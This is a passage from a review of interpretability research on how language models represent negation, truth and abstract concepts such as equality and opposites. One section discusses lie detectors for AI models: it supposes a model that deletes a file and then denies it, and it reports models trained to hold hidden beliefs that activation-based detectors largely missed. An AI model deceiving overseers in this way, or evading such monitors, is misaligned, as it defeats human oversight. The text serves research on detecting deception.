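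Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements and that several of them failed to use it. The perfect probe scores don't establish that the models represented it, because Laubrock trained those probes on negated statements alone. A probe can succeed on such statements by detecting whether the statement without the negation is true and reversing the answer.

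Another of Laubrock's probes suggests that this is what happened in two of the models. The probe was trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones, and it scored −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. As Laubrock says, the probe's direction encoded whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. In the versions of these models fine-tuned on example conversations, the same kind of probe scored +0.69 and +3.05. The base models may therefore have represented the fact and the "not" without combining them, or they may have represented their product only weakly. A probe trained on plain and negated statements together would help to show which.

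Laubrock also copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer-12 states at the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers. Fine-tuning therefore changed how this model encodes a negated statement, not only how it uses that encoding. In Apertus, copying the states at the statement's tokens transferred at most 23%, and most of the change was at the tokens that follow the statement. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did not have the problem that fine-tuning corrected in the other two.

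A representation may also fail to affect a model's answer because the model can't put it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes that a model can report only a small part of its internal state. For each word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and others found a direction by calculating how small changes in the activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. When they suppressed the part of the state made up of these directions, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Training a model to be an assistant also changed what appeared in this part. If the Apertus base model represented truth outside this part and the fine-tuned model represented it inside, that would explain why only the fine-tuned model answers correctly,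 but nobody seems to have tested this on negated statements.

### What this means for lie detectors

Researchers hope to detect lies by checking whether a model's activations represent its own statement as false. Suppose a model deletes a file and then writes "I did not delete the file". A probe that tracks whether the deletion happened, instead of whether the sentence is true, would wrongly rate the denial as true. Training a probe on both plain and negated statements helps to avoid this error. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier this way, and it detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

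Training data can accidentally hold things other than polarity constant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, three models played characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably, particularly when separating correct from incorrect answers from the same character. The algebra is similar to that of negation. If q is +1 for an ordinary speaker and −1 for one who believes the opposite of the facts, then "true according to the speaker" is τ × q. A probe trained only on ordinary speakers can't distinguish this from τ.

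Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction nearly perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Probes trained on simple facts also failed on statements that required counting how many of several cities are in a country.

Even a probe that reads truth correctly can't identify a lie by itself. The Apertus base model ranked false negated statements above true ones. A detector that compared its answers with a good truth probe would flag them as lies, although the model may only have failed to take the "not" into account. To test detectors on something closer to lying, Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations had worked better in more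 capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. A language model that read the reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

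## Are abstract concepts represented in the way concrete ones are?

A colour has a place on the colour wheel and a key has a place in a box, so researchers can compare a model's internal states with something outside the text. But abstract concepts such as justice and availability have no shape, order or location. Suppose Anna and her brother have agreed to share the key, and she moves it so that he can't find it. Most readers would call this unfair. The unfairness depends on the agreement, the move and Anna's reason for it together, so no single thing in the scene corresponds to it.

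A model's internal representation of an abstract concept could still be judged by whether it matches what people associate with the word, since they largely agree on this. It could also be judged by whether it reflects the concept's relations to other concepts, such as theft being a kind of crime or "unfair" being the opposite of "fair", and whether it distinguishes the cases the concept applies to from those it doesn't.

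A model could meet one of these standards and fail another. It might represent theft as a kind of crime but fail to recognise a theft in a story, or recognise the theft but associate the word "theft" with quite different things than people do. Shani likewise treats judging similarity, drawing inferences and sorting things into categories as separate operations. When Shani turned nine theories of concepts into procedures for categorising the same items, the procedures gave different results.

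### What comes to mind

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared 21 language models with people by repeating earlier psychology experiments. In one, participants read an abstract noun and listed four things that came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, which the instructions illustrated with example answers for "sympathy": things one can sense or do ("hug"), social situations ("friends"), internal states such as emotions ("joy"), and mere verbal associations ("sun").

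For each word, they calculated the share of answers in each category. They then checked whether the words that drew many emotional answers from people also drew many from a model, and did the same for the other categories. The table gives the average correlation for the best model on each task. The human ceiling is the correlation expected between two groups of people.

| Task | Words | Best model | Human ceiling |
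|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 293 abstract | 0.38 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 235 abstract | 0.37 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 0.92 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 119 concrete | 0.53 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.92 |
| Rating words on 14 dimensions | 751 of both kinds | 0.76 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.87 |

In the first experiment, 32.5% of people's answers concerned internal states and 26% were verbal associations, compared with 13.5% and 44.7% of GPT-5.4's answers. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest score, 0.20. The models' answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's.

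The ceiling of 0.97 is an estimate from published averages, and it seems high given that only ten people answered for each word. The original words were also German, while the models received English translations. Both problems are smaller in the second experiment, whose ceiling comes from the individual answers of about 30 people per word. The gap there is nearly as large.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Their results only partly support this, because the best model was far below the human ceiling even for concrete words. A safer conclusion is that models list properties differently from people for both kinds of word, and that the difference is greater for abstract ones.

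Changing the instructions helped little. When the researchers told models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Telling models to draw on moments they had personally experienced lowered the scores of all three models tested. Given the same prompt, two base models scored 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for the versions trained to follow instructions. That training may account for some of the gap, but the base models needed extra worked examples, which can also influence the answers.

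### Why models rate words more like people than they list properties

In the rating task, people and models rated their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" on a scale from 1 to 7. The two tasks used different sets of words, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared them on 93 words and three categories that appeared in both. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for listing properties.

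The rating prompt names the dimension, so a model only has to judge how strongly the word relates to it. To list properties, a model has to choose four items from everything connected with the word, and small differences in probability can change the lists a lot. Suppose a model links "justice" with courts, laws, anger and relief, but "court" and "law" are slightly more probable. Its lists will then contain few emotions, even if its rating for emotion matches people's. Chlapanis and colleagues similarly conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely.

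This evidence is all correlations between answers. To look inside the models, the researchers searched the sparse autoencoders of Gemma 3 4B and 12B for features that track people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. Choosing features by how well they match inflates these correlations, but with 751 words, an unrelated feature would rarely exceed about 0.2 by chance.

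Some features correlated with people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Gemma 3 4B's ratings on the sensory dimensions had a correlation of −0.09 with people's, while one of its features reached 0.58. But that feature responds mainly to food, and the 751 nouns include many concrete ones, so the correlation is weak evidence about how the model represents abstract words. Among the features that the researchers could inspect online, the one that best matched social content responded mainly to words for family members.

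When the researchers fixed features of this kind at a high value in Gemma 3 4B, the model listed more properties of the matching category. The increase was 14.7 percentage points for social properties and 9.4 for internal states. The features can therefore influence the lists, but the researchers treat this result as a check on what the features mean, not as evidence about how the model normally makes its lists.

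### Brain recordings from seven listeners

Models' representations can also be compared with people's brain activity. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) predicted the recorded brain activity of seven people who listened to stories in a scanner. One set of predictions used the internal states of LLaMA2-7B at layer 15, and another used scores for 65 properties of each word, such as how strongly it relates to faces, taste or duration. Four other language models supplied the scores.

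If the two sources explain overlapping parts of the brain activity, the overlap is

shared = (explained by the model) + (explained by the properties) − (explained by both together)

Across the whole brain, the model explained 3.9% of the variation, the properties 2.8%, and both together 3.9%, so the shared part was 2.8%. Kolling and Toneva repeated the calculation with only the ten properties with the most concrete names, such as "face" and "music", and with the ten with the most abstract names, such as "cognition" and "benefit". The concrete properties shared more explained variation with the model than the abstract ones did, both across the whole brain and in three of four language regions.

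The concrete properties may share more with LLaMA2-7B because they predict the brain recordings better, not because the model captures concrete meaning better than abstract meaning. With all 65 properties, 98% of what the properties explained was shared with the model. If that is roughly true of the smaller sets too, the sets that predict the recordings better will also share more with the model. If the model lacked abstract information that the brain uses, the abstract properties should have explained more of the brain activity that the model could not. Kolling and Toneva expected this but did not find it. Their results are correlational and cover only one layer of one model.

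### Kinds within kinds

The relations between concepts provide a standard that does not depend on what people think of first. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the relation "is a kind of". They define one concept as subordinate to another if every word for the first is also a word for the second. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every word for a mammal, such as "dog" or "tiger", is also a word for an animal.

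At the last step of its computation, a language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its internal state with a vector for that word. Adding a vector a to the state therefore changes the score of "dog" by a · g(dog), where g(dog) is the vector for "dog". Park and colleagues require a vector for "animal" to make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with a. From this they prove that the vector for a narrower concept equals the vector for the broader one plus a part at right angles to it:

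animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

They tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. The angles were close to 90 degrees, as predicted, but not when the researchers paired a category with a random "parent".

Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" also raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the scores of reptiles relative to mammals by only −0.06. These changes depend only on the direction and the word vectors, not on the model's input text. So although the experiment resembles an intervention, it tests the geometry again rather than the model's processing.

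Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such right angles are trivial in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they should not. For example, suppose each of four animal words has its own axis, so that the vectors contain no information about meaning. The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of the two that are birds is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between these averages is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the first average is 0. The right angle appears only because the birds are included among the animals.

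Park and colleagues had found the same effect when they shuffled the word vectors. They therefore estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the sampled birds were no longer all among the sampled animals. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors, whose cosines were about −0.2, but remained for the real ones. This control addresses the problem in the example, so the real vectors seem to reflect the hierarchy.

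*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces the hierarchical geometry of concepts to the kind of word counts that also produce circles of months. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each score 1 with themselves, 0.3 with the other word in their branch and 0.1 with each word in the other branch. After the constant pattern, the strongest pattern in the table of scores is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The patterns that separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish" have eigenvalues of only 0.7.

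Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before fine ones in this way whenever the scores fall steadily with distance in a regular two-way tree. They tested many sampled trees of 15 words and found the predicted pattern in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Vectors built from the fitted word counts alone also had nearly the same right angles that Park and colleagues had reported. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful.

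The pattern appeared in trees of words under "cognition" as well as in trees of organisms, so in this respect Gemma 2B arranges abstract words much as it does concrete ones. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small difference on another test. A method for combining two concepts outperformed simpler methods by the widest margin in physical domains and by slightly less in abstract ones.

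All of this evidence concerns how word vectors are arranged. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of a model's internal layers as an open question.

### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a model uses the relation "is the opposite of". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated the model's MLPs with a network of sparse features, then traced which features affected which others.

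Much of the circuit was the same in all three languages, including the features for smallness, the idea of an opposite, and largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and led the model to output that language's word for "large".

The researchers then changed parts of the circuit separately. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the word for "cold". The model therefore encodes the relation separately from the word it applies to, as one would expect if it represents "opposite" as a relation rather than just storing finished phrases.

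The relation between opposites is abstract because nobody can point to an opposite and because the features aren't specific to one language. But the experiment used very common word pairs, so the model could have learned each pair separately and used the features for opposites only to select the right kind of association. The experiment also doesn't show how the model represents a concept such as justice, which has no short list of correct answers.

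### Recognising equality in a story

To use an abstract concept, a model has to connect it with particular events. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied this connection for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and patriotism, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families.

For each value, the researchers collected 800 short explanations of general statements, half of them about the value. GPT-4o scored every word in them for how strongly it related to the value, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict the scores. They then applied the probes to stories about particular events. In one story about curiosity, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probe for a value tended to respond more strongly to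 stories about that value than to stories about the other values. The probes also identified the right value in written reasoning about decisions.

But the probes learned to detect whether a text is *relevant* to a value, and a story about blatant inequality is highly relevant to equality. Their success therefore doesn't show that the models represent whether people in a story are treated equally. A better test would use pairs of stories with nearly the same words, such as one where two people receive the same pay for the same work and one where they don't. Language models also wrote many of the texts and supplied the scores, so the probes' accuracy mostly measures agreement with other models.

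Zhang and colleagues also added the probe directions to the models' activations, which changed how often the models judged an event relevant to the value and which of two actions they chose. For example, strengthening the direction for equality made Qwen3-8B more likely to choose the option associated with equality. These results provide causal evidence, and choosing an action is closer to applying a value than judging relevance is.

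The same intervention hardly changed judgements about the abstract explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" in the model. A simpler possibility is that the models were already nearly certain about the explanations, whereas the researchers had removed events on which a model was already strongly decided. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but it raises 99% only to 99.9%. The same change in log-odds could therefore have a large effect on the probabilities for events but almost none on those for explanations. Comparing texts about which the models were equally uncertain would show whether any difference remains.

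### One vector for every context?

Probing for equality with a single direction assumes that the model represents the concept in much the same way wherever it occurs. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined how far context changes the vector for a word. They tested about 1,000 words in 23 base models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. Each word appeared in a neutral prompt and in five others, each of which directed attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. To measure the shift that each context causes, they subtracted the word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in each of the others.

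No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these shifts. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report detailed figures, the more abstract a word was, the more the direction of its shift tended to differ from the average direction for all words (correlations between concreteness and this difference ranged from −0.21 to −0.41). Abstract words did not consistently shift more than concrete ones.

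If this holds for words such as "equality", adding one fixed vector will reproduce a context's effect less accurately for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. But even a correlation of −0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Hu and colleagues also did not change any activations, so it is unclear whether these differences affect what the models write.
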